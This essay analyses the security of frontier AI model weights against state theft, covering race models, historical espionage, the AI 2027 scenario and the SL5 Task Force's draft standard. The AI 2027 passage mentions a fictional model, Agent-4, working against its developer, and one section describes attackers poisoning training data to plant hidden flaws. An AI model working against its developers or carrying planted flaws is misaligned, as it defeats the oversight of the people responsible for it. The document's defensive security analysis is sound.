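Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause the disaster too, as when both sides run risky tests. Each state then takes less care, because it alone bears the burden of its precautions while both sides share the benefit. Their formula for states that don't know their own capabilities implies that, if both sides' care counts equally and enmity is 0.9, states choose only 55 per cent as much safety as when only the winner's care matters. The three developers in the earlier example have a similar problem.

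This model also leaves out theft of the technology. It includes espionage only as a reason each state may know the other's capability. That knowledge can calm a race if it shows a wide gap. In the 1950s the US Air Force privately but wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

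More recent models allow the players to react to each other during the race. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and tries to explain the difficulty. In its model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits grows as they progress. When the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens.

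In the same economists' later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two level firms do better by both keeping pace with safety than by both racing when

hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here the hazard is a yearly rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by holding back. If their profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race and safety advances at half their top speed, the threshold is a hazard of 10 per cent a year. Above the threshold they may still race, because each might gain by speeding up alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms only race when the risk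 is low, only pace when it is high, and may do either in between.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the view that great danger brings restraint. In its model, players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting too unattractive.

Whichever is right about accidents, Fudenberg and Koh's reason for restraint does not apply to theft between states. The two firms they analyze each want the other to be careful because both fear the same disaster, but a state that hopes to steal an AI model wants its owner to be careless. American companies have a common interest in preventing theft, since a theft from any of them could erase their country's lead, but the harm to each company's profits may be too small to make it slow down.

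Security can also make it harder for firms to hold back to avoid accidents. In the later model, Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are less able to hold back together if each can hide its latest capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An isolated campus with few visitors would make capabilities easier to hide. Developers could reduce this problem by letting outsiders test their unreleased models, which reveals what a model can do without exposing its weights.

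Theft looks more like the risk in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, developers who follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while those who ignore the procedures bear the risk themselves. The model accounts for the victim's loss but leaves out the thief's gain. A theft could also endanger everyone, because stealing a leading state's model weights is a quick way for a lagging state to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two such states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

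In these models the players are either companies or states, but the choice about campuses involves both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements between countries to restrain AI, takes the trailing country's research programme as given and does not work out how domestic companies and governments would respond to one another. How much delay a national security rule could justify therefore remains a matter of judgement, informed by simple calculations like those above.

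### Whether to give up on keeping states out

If security against a state uses up so much of a developer's lead, developers might do better to aim for weaker security. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang took this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called information security that could keep out a superpower "implausible", and proposed defences strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who want to release weights for ideological reasons.

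Their main argument is that the United States would lose much of the talent that produced its lead if it tried to close every route for espionage, an effort that could take years of extreme focus. They wrote that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would struggle to obtain clearance. Companies would have to remove these people, who might then work for rivals abroad, and move the rest to an isolated site.

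They also worried less about a rival state stealing weights than about weights becoming public. A rival superpower has its own reasons for caution, whereas any terrorist who wanted to make a biological weapon could obtain public weights, which nobody could withdraw. They wanted superpowers to compete in areas such as chip and drone production instead of trying to be the only country with capable AI. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to delay a campus to protect a lead.

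The rest of their case depends on a theory of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage will restrain everyone. A campus that no rival could penetrate would upset this balance. They estimate that burying data centres to protect them from missiles would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Those figures are little help in estimating the cost of preventing theft, because burying a data centre would not stop a bribed engineer from stealing from it.

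Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, pointed out that this kind of deterrence requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. It would be hard to hit that range and harder to stay in it. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous, so defences that stop a criminal gang today may not stop one in two years.

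Allowing states to steal model weights also makes it harder to keep those weights from terrorists, the group Hendrycks and colleagues most want to exclude. Once a foreign government has a copy, the original developer cannot control how well that government guards it. Terrorists would gain access if the copy were stolen again or published.

Brundage agreed with much of their diagnosis. He accepted that requiring clearances for everyone at American AI companies was not viable, and he expected protecting most algorithmic secrets to cost too much. But he replied that developers could protect the weights of their most capable models without protecting everything else.

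Brundage would rely on a restrictive interface like the one described earlier, which lets staff even train a model further without direct access to its weights. Hardware and software at both ends of every cable would pass only approved kinds of traffic, up to a daily limit. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights, and no one could go near the chips unobserved. Developers could tighten these rules only for their most sensitive models. Foreign researchers could keep their jobs, which removes much of the objection about talent.

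He compared weights with the private keys that secure internet commerce. Those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Weights are far larger than a key, which helps the defender, as the earlier figures on outgoing traffic showed. But a key can stay in a vault for most of its life, while a busy model's weights are in use on many chips at all hours, which gives an attacker more opportunities to steal them.

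Brundage wanted to address the problem of competition by having governments and philanthropists pay for shared tools, such as well-documented designs for secure interfaces. He also wanted them to fund confidential computing, which protects data and weights inside the chip while it processes them. When he wrote, this technology did not yet work at the scale of a full production model, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. If the work succeeded, all three developers in the earlier example could improve their security together without any of them paying for the research alone.

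Brundage's plan does not stop a rival with the necessary chips from using stolen training methods to build its own weights. He replied that methods are valuable only when someone runs them on computing hardware, which governments can control to some extent, so his proposal relies on export controls continuing to work.

Shared research also does not remove the delay. It lowers the price of a security measure, but each company still has to install the measure and put up with the inconvenience. Developers can adopt a common software library in an existing data centre, although even that takes time away from other work. Guarded cable routes and tamper-resistant chips are harder to add later. IAPS found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than a retrofit, and sometimes the only option. For those measures, shared designs will help only if developers have them before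 they settle the layout and order the hardware.

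## Evidence from past thefts and from scenarios

The break-even formula depends on the chance of a theft and how much of the lead would remain after one. The examples so far have used made-up values for both. Past thefts are little help in estimating the chance, but they are more useful for estimating the remaining lead, because historians and economists have tried to work out how much time some thieves saved and what else those thieves needed.

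### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Soviet intelligence had received from two separate spies. The historian David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that, on the best estimates, Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean spying saved them two to three years. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's view more loosely, as a saving of "months or even years".

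Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the theft saved any time. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from this history, he argues that Soviet scientists put so much work into checking, rechecking and adapting everything the spies sent that they might have done as well by themselves. Gordin accepts that the spying removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but it also calls his figure a subjective guess, since he had no model of how the project would have gone without the spies.

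The project's delays make the question hard to settle. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes them. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, originally aimed for a bomb in 1947. A Soviet team sent to Germany in May 1945 found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. But in August, Soviet leaders still didn't know where they would get the uranium for the whole project. Later the engineers had to close their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

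So mines and reactors were probably on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date, for much of the time. A stolen bomb design saves no time while the builders are waiting for plutonium. But because they had the design, they knew how to use the plutonium when it came. Otherwise they might have fallen back on the simpler uranium bomb, and the material for that arrived only in 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate. This is an inference, and Soviet physicists might have worked out the plutonium design themselves by then.

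Soviet physicists were certainly good enough to use the intelligence they received. In 1941, before any useful intelligence had reached them, two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. The Soviet Union also put enormous resources into the project. Official figures for 1951 show over 600,000 people working on it, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that a poor economy could do this only because Stalin could sacrifice everything else to it.

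The hydrogen bomb is closer to a controlled comparison. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on an American design, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem but gave the stolen information to only one. The first design the Soviet Union tested, in August 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group. By then American physicists had abandoned the design Fuchs described. This is only one comparison, but it shows that a thief who copies unfinished research can also copy its mistakes.

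Soviet leaders wasted some of their intelligence because they didn't trust it. A British report that explained how to build a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. This problem would be smaller for someone who stole model weights, because they could load the file, give the model some tasks and know within hours whether it works, although a hidden flaw would be harder to find. Gordin's reason for doubting that the Soviets saved time therefore applies better to algorithmic secrets, which a thief has to test by running experiments.

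American estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb show that a country can overestimate its lead. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Gordin found that the people with the most secret information made the longest estimates, and that none of them explicitly allowed for spying. Groves knew more about the spying than anyone else, but he seems to have left it out of his estimate.

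Even if the theft saved two or three years, historians can still disagree about whether that mattered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that it did. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the United States. FAS stresses that the West didn't use its nuclear monopoly to attack or to attempt risky expansion. A lead of a few months in AI would raise the same question of what whoever is ahead would do with it.

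### East German industrial espionage

The best evidence on what thieves usually gain, which a single famous theft can't show, comes from *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020). The paper uses a database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service recorded what its informants sent home, and it covers the whole flow of information from 1970 to 1989. This includes reports that turned out to be worthless, which histories of successful spies tend to leave out.

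They sorted the information by industry and compared the amount in each industry with the gap between West and East German productivity there. They measured total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information, as would be expected if spying helped. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying.

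The estimate could be wrong if East German spies concentrated on industries that were going to improve anyway, or that were also getting Western technology legally. Glitz and Meyersson tested for other kinds of technology transfer and found that the result held, which makes the estimate more credible, though no statistical method can fully replace an experiment.

Two of their more detailed results bear on AI. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality reports, which supports protecting a few things very strongly and accepting that others may leak. The industries already close to the West German level also gained the most. A firm that was far behind presumably lacked the machines, suppliers or skills to apply what the spies sent.

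Leading Chinese AI developers are only months behind the frontier, so they resemble the industries that gained most from past thefts. They could probably apply a stolen training method quickly, but their small lag also limits how much they can gain.

The study measures productivity, not time, so it can't supply a residual lead for the formula. But it shows that twenty years of organised theft by one of the world's most effective intelligence services narrowed a productivity gap without closing it.

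### The F-35 fighter

American newspapers reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, a stealth fighter then in development. American officials later attributed thefts of its designs to China. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on developing the aircraft. The FC-31, a Chinese fighter with a very similar shape, first flew in 2012.

The FC-31 flew with Russian engines. Chinese companies had long had trouble making high-performance jet engines, and drawings of an airframe did not solve that problem. A developed version, the J-35A, did not make its public debut until November 2024, some fifteen years after the first reports of the theft. Nobody outside China can say how long the same work would have taken without the stolen files. The files may have saved China years of design and testing but still left it with years of manufacturing problems.

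In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) use cases like this to argue that imitating weapons is harder than it was a century ago, even though stealing files is easier. In their view, modern weapons have become so complex that a hacker can't copy much of the necessary knowledge, which is held by experienced teams and their suppliers.

How well the F-35 case applies to AI depends on what the thief takes. A stolen AI chip design is like a stolen fighter design, because the thief still needs a factory able to make it. Model weights are a finished product, and the thief needs only chips to run them. The F-35 case supports the view that a thief would struggle to build the next model, but it gives little reason to think the thief would struggle to use the stolen one.

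### The public record of theft from AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The April 2026 episode at Anthropic, described earlier, doesn't change that.

Weights have leaked, however. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a version of a model by the French company Mistral also appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither shows whether a state could steal weights from a guarded campus.

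In the best-documented theft from a frontier developer, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said the files described Google's AI chips and the systems built around them, including the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

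Those files could help someone plan a large AI data centre, but a thief would need access to an advanced factory to make the chips. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding took the secrets and whom he meant to benefit, but not that anyone built anything faster, so the case gives no estimate of time saved.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an attacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's latest technology. The attacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models, and the company did not report the breach to the authorities. A good idea from such a forum might save a rival months of work or be worth nothing, and outsiders can't tell which.

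Known thefts are a biased sample, since somebody had to notice each one and make it public, which can take decades. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed information about the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union from 1944 to 1946. Historians attributed the speed of the Soviet project to three other spies, and Seborer's role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). Failed attempts are also missing from the record, because a company has little reason to announce that somebody tried to steal from it.

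The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent estimate that a state has stolen frontier weights, and assume the public would learn of such a theft one time in five. Finding no public case should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. If the public would learn of it four times in five, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends mostly on how often thefts become public, and nobody knows how often that is.

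Rivals' progress would reveal some thefts. No Chinese company has suddenly released a model equal to the best American one, which would raise suspicion of theft. But a government that wanted a stolen model for intelligence work could run it in secret for a long time.

### AI 2027 and the theft of Agent-2

No theft of model weights is publicly known, so anyone who wants to think one through has to imagine it. The most detailed attempt is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. They based it on trends in computing and benchmarks, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. It tells one possible story month by month, with an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese one, DeepCent. When they published it, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive,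 though their median estimates were somewhat later.

One of them, Dean (2025), wrote a separate account of the security assumptions. *Security Forecast* applies RAND's five levels separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. A company has a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking them within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of preventing the loss of a tenth of the past month's most important ideas, which would fit in a kilobyte of text.

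| Date | OpenBrain's level for weights | Level for secrets | Employees with access to recent secrets | Of these, working for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The starting figure of five spies per thousand employees is Dean's rough estimate of the rate among the thousand most important people on the American atomic bomb project. His text puts the top level for secrets in 2028, after several months of further work, so this detail is less settled than the table suggests.

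In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its defences. China's leadership therefore waits for a better model instead of stealing the current one. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House.

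Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, because it has not placed its people well enough. It routinely obtains American algorithmic secrets but has no serious AI project to use them in. The East German industries that were too far behind to benefit from stolen technology had much the same problem.

By August 2027 DeepCent has improved the stolen model and cut OpenBrain's lead from six months to two. It still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In the earlier formula, the residual lead is a third of the original. If a theft is certain without strong security, as it is in the story, the longest delay worth accepting equals the number of months the theft would erase, which here is four.

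DeepCent falls further behind OpenBrain in ability, though, even as the gap in months shrinks. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes its research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, so a six-month lead equals about nine months of ordinary progress. The multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so a two-month lead at those speeds equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

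The shorter lead still does harm in the story. When OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company, they ask to stop using it until they understand the problem. The main argument against pausing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. This illustrates Aschenbrenner's worry about small leads.

The scenario's two-month gap follows from assumptions such as China's share of the world's chips, the power of the stolen model and the date of the theft, so it isn't evidence that a theft would erase two-thirds of a real lead. DeepCent would have drawn level if it had more chips, and gained little if it had fewer. The scenario is useful because it states such assumptions openly, so readers can compare them with events. Two of them, DeepCent's six-month lag and OpenBrain's SL3 rating in 2026, look reasonable so far because they roughly match the real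 estimates given earlier.

Dean also used polls of security professionals to set some of the assumptions. In November 2024, 27 people answered questions at an AI security workshop in Berkeley. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government with a budget of over $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months.

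A smaller poll in January 2025, of about ten people, asked for probabilities. The scenario is more optimistic about American security than their answers were:

| Question | Average answer in the poll | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals American weights in 2027, will the government know within a month? | 47% | It learns almost at once |
| Will a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate project reach SL5 before 2028? | 42% | OpenBrain reaches it for weights in December 2027 |
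| After a theft, will the government urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 33% | The effort takes about a year |

Dean says he raised the first two estimates because, in the story, AI advances faster and the government pays more attention than respondents might have expected. That is reasonable for a consistent plot, but it means the scenario's dates are not the professionals' forecast. The polls are also small and unpublished, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried than colleagues who do not.

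In the scenario, China steals weights only once. A reader asked in an online discussion why a state with insiders already in place would not steal again, or copy later models from their answers. One of the authors replied that a second theft had been a toss-up when they wrote the story. They left it out mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and much slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it would have gained less from a second theft.

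After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. The next model, Agent-3, is a file of about 10 terabytes, and a similar theft would now take more than three months. The scenario assumes that closing the connections barely slows OpenBrain's research. If that is right, a developer could get much of the benefit of strong security with very little delay, and OpenBrain should have closed them before the theft.

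A researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario was less confident in this defence. Developers have been moving towards smaller models with more training after the first stage, and thieves may be able to compress what they take more than the scenario assumes. The reviewer guessed that China would steal the results of that later training again, and probably a full set of weights too. Dean expects the file to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 by December, which would halve the time it takes to copy out at any given speed. A limit on outgoing traffic that is safe for one model may be too loose for its successor, so a developer that relies on one has to keep tightening it or add defences that don't depend on file size.

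## What engineers say state-level security would add

A limit on outgoing traffic needs only a few devices at the edge of a network. Most other defences against a state involve walls, chips and staffing, and a developer has to arrange them long before it needs them. Thiergart and colleagues list these measures in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026. About 100 specialists from frontier developers, government and data centre companies helped develop and test it. Contributors included OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this doesn't mean either company endorses the standard.

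The draft, version 0.1, leaves most ordinary security measures to later versions and gives no costs. Its main use case is a developer whose models are close to doing all of its AI research. Such a company would gain more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so the protected network in the draft has no internet connection and no outside customers. A developer that still depended on its customers would have to serve them from other machines, with models whose theft would do less harm.

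### Walls, doors and chips

Every machine on the protected network sits in a room built to ICD 705, the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secrets. Such a room is usually called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every opening for power, cooling or fire suppression must preserve the barrier. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power conditioning prevents a spy from learning what the machines are doing by monitoring the supply line. Builders have plenty of experience with offices of this kind, but an AI hall is probably harder to build. It uses far more electricity and must remove the heat, so its shell needs more and larger openings.

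The racks that process the weights get a second layer of protection from shielded cabinets, which cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the cabinets need to reduce emissions that much.

People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The draft sorts staff into five grades by level of access. Only people vetted for the top grade may enter without an escort, and they must enter at least two at a time. A visiting repair technician needs a top-grade escort throughout. In a building with tens of thousands of chips, something is usually broken, so a shortage of top-grade staff could leave expensive machines idle. Companies would vet top-grade staff themselves, using a questionnaire modelled on the government's and interviews with people who know them, and would repeat the check every 13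 months. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough against a state, or whether companies will need the government's help.

The developer has least control over the chips. A chip that handles protected weights should run only approved code, encrypt what it sends to neighbouring chips, resist physical tampering, and block the computer that controls it from accessing its memory, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker takes over that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on that computer's processor for part of this, and chipmakers don't currently claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Chip designers need years to develop these features and must include them before a chip goes to manufacture. A developer that asks for them after its chips arrive must wait for a later generation.

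A developer may be able to avoid some of this by restricting its chips to a small set of programs that its engineers have checked and found unable to leak data, even in combination. It would not have to wait for the chipmaker, but its own programming would be harder.

### Why the weights stay in one place

Inside the isolated network, Thiergart and colleagues would put the most valuable models into weight enclaves, smaller networks that contain every machine with direct access to the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave has to fit in a single physical facility, and no cable may connect one enclave to another. Data too large to send out under the limit has to be moved on an encrypted drive.

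This rule could change how developers build more than any wall would. A developer that can't get enough power in one place may want to spread a training run over several sites, which then have to exchange a lot of data. Each group of chips works on different training examples and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then combine their changes so that they all hold the same model. A full set of changes contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model itself.

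For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, two sites need a link of about 185 megabits per second to exchange one full set of changes a day. A thief who controlled that link could copy the whole model in a day. Under a cap of one megabit per second, a single exchange would take six months. Compression can shrink the changes, which eases the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a link fast enough for ordinary training is usually fast enough for theft.

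A courier can easily carry two terabytes on a drive, but not often enough for normal training, which combines the changes after every step. A step takes seconds or minutes, while a daily courier allows only 90 exchanges in a three-month run. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by drive could work for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. They accept that the rule may make training across distant sites infeasible and have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace the drives.

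Much also depends on whether "facility" means one building or can include several joined by guarded cables. Under the broader definition, a developer could train a model across a gigawatt campus as one enclave. Under the narrower one, it would have to fit the whole training run into one building or divide up its campus.

The outgoing limit also affects daily use. Suppose the cap is one megabit per second and each token, a fragment of a word, takes four bytes. About 31,000 tokens can leave the enclave every second, which is the full output of about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of that output is intermediate reasoning, deleting it before the transfer makes room for about 6,000 copies. The draft suggests doing this, and also suggests sending out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

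### Preparing now and switching later

The Task Force wants developers to start the slow work now so that they are ready by 2028 or 2029 for the six-month switch described earlier. It doesn't expect them to work under these rules today. The six months are a goal, and the figure has varied. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, gives three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* and one to three months in a staff biography, *Lisa Thiergart*.

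How much this security option slows a project depends on which measures a developer must settle before building. The draft identifies the slow measures but doesn't schedule them, so the division below is an inference from it.

| Measure | Settle before building or buying | Leave until a model needs SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms | Shell, openings, power conditioning, vestibules | Ban on wireless devices |
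| Weight enclave | Space and power for all its machines in one facility | Moving the weights in and setting the outgoing limit |
| AI chips | Security features in the chip's design | Refusal of all unapproved code |
| Protected network | Guarded cable routes and encryption devices | Cutting every outside connection |
| Staff | A vetting programme and enough vetted people | Two-person rule and escorts |
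| Software | Tools for testing and approving code | Ban on writing and running code interactively |

Most of the research friction is in the right-hand column, so the option postpones it. The work in the left-hand column costs money from the start and may cause delays. Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. He is probably right about developing tools, such as better ways to check software, because specialists can do that work while everyone else carries on. But designing a shielded hall requires decisions about a real building, and a developer that chooses one huge site over three smaller ones bears the consequences even if it never switches to SL5. Engineers who spend a year negotiating chip features are also unavailable for other work.

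Inspection could upset the timetable too. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, a trade magazine article about ordinary SCIFs, says approval typically takes 12 to 18 months and new requirements could double this. In a presentation on the same rules, the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) explains that staff may install classified networks and servers only after approval, though an interim approval can let equipment in sooner. If an AI campus followed that procedure, the company might be unable to install its chips even after the hall was finished. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the company's own security chief certify the building, but they also ask whether self-certification gives any real assurance. A developer that expects to need the government's approval should get it before it needs the switch, since approval alone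 could take two or three times the six months.

Nobody has yet made such a switch. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, which should show how realistic the six months are. Most of the security professionals in the 2024 poll described earlier doubted that even a very well-funded government could secure a whole frontier project that fast. The question didn't assume years of preparation, so their answer doesn't refute the Task Force's target, but it suggests that the target is unrealistic without them.

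According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so an option ready in 2029 could arrive a year after the model it was meant to protect. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks protection is likely to arrive after the model if developers continue on their present course.

### Running a finished model and training a new one

A finished model needs much less from the outside world than a model in training. Its weights no longer change, so engineers can freeze the software around it. The questions it receives and the answers it returns are tiny compared with the weights, so a strict limit on outgoing data does little harm. Each site can hold its own copy and run independently, although every extra copy is another target for theft.

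The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models, and concludes that the standards were not designed for this purpose. Ordinary data centres concentrate on traffic that crosses their boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips inside it. The volume may be too great for the usual monitoring tools, and the networks between chips have no built-in points for inspecting traffic. A long run also saves checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model that let it restart after a failure, and a thief can steal a checkpoint as easily as the final weights. When security staff suspect an intrusion, they have to weigh pausing the run to investigate against the cost of the lost computing time.

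Training also takes in enormous amounts of outside data, which an attacker may have altered to plant a hidden flaw. A low limit on outgoing traffic does not prevent this, because the altered data is incoming. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until they have screened it, but add that nobody can yet reliably detect a skilled attacker's alterations.

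Running a model securely is easy only if few people use it. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract its weights or other secrets through the connection. He said decades of testing have shown that a company can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI models have no such record. This weakens Brundage's comparison of weights with private keys. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was still an open question whether developers could run models at SL5 at all.

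In 2024 RAND called for a device that would hold the model weights and expose only a narrow interface. It remains a proposal. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, describes it as a sealed module that stores the weights and does all the computing inside a tamper-resistant boundary. According to the agenda, existing protections, including confidential computing, were not built for sustained attacks by the most capable opponents. Anthropic describes its work on confidential inference, which keeps data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, as one part of its effort to protect weights.

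RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for a building that only runs finished models. The designers divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. They would use mathematical proofs to check the rules for exchanging data between parts, and would leave out every feature the building doesn't need, down to the level of circuits.

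RAND says that developers or governments could build such a centre to SL5 today with proven technology. Two years earlier, it had judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The new judgement applies to a narrow task, in a building with few connections, fixed software and hardly anyone allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. It recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its confidence comes from a design rather than a building that has withstood an attack.

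Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young accepted similar limits in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), their plan for keeping a state out of an AI data centre. They settled on a special-purpose building with fixed software, no networking, few people on site, and a service that users can reach only intermittently and with delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

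If they are right, frontier developers have a serious problem, because their researchers change the software every day and need general-purpose campuses. The SL5 draft proposes a compromise that seals the weights in an enclave and allows freer experiments in the network outside it. Whether that works is probably the most important engineering question for a developer that wants to train models securely, and RAND's inference design doesn't resolve it.

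### From a study to full-scale sites

In his essay for IFP, Nevo proposes moving from the easier task to the harder one. Government agencies would first study feasibility, including whether they could convert existing government or commercial buildings. They would then fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main stage of training. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead the construction of full-scale SL5 sites only after the pilots had worked. The government would own and run these sites with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

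Besides testing equipment, the pilots could run sensitive models for the government and house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was too important to leave on an ordinary campus. They are a cheap form of the security option because a small building can hold the weights of a very large model. But such a building can run only a few copies, and it protects the weights only once they arrive, by which time a spy inside the training campus would have had months to take them.

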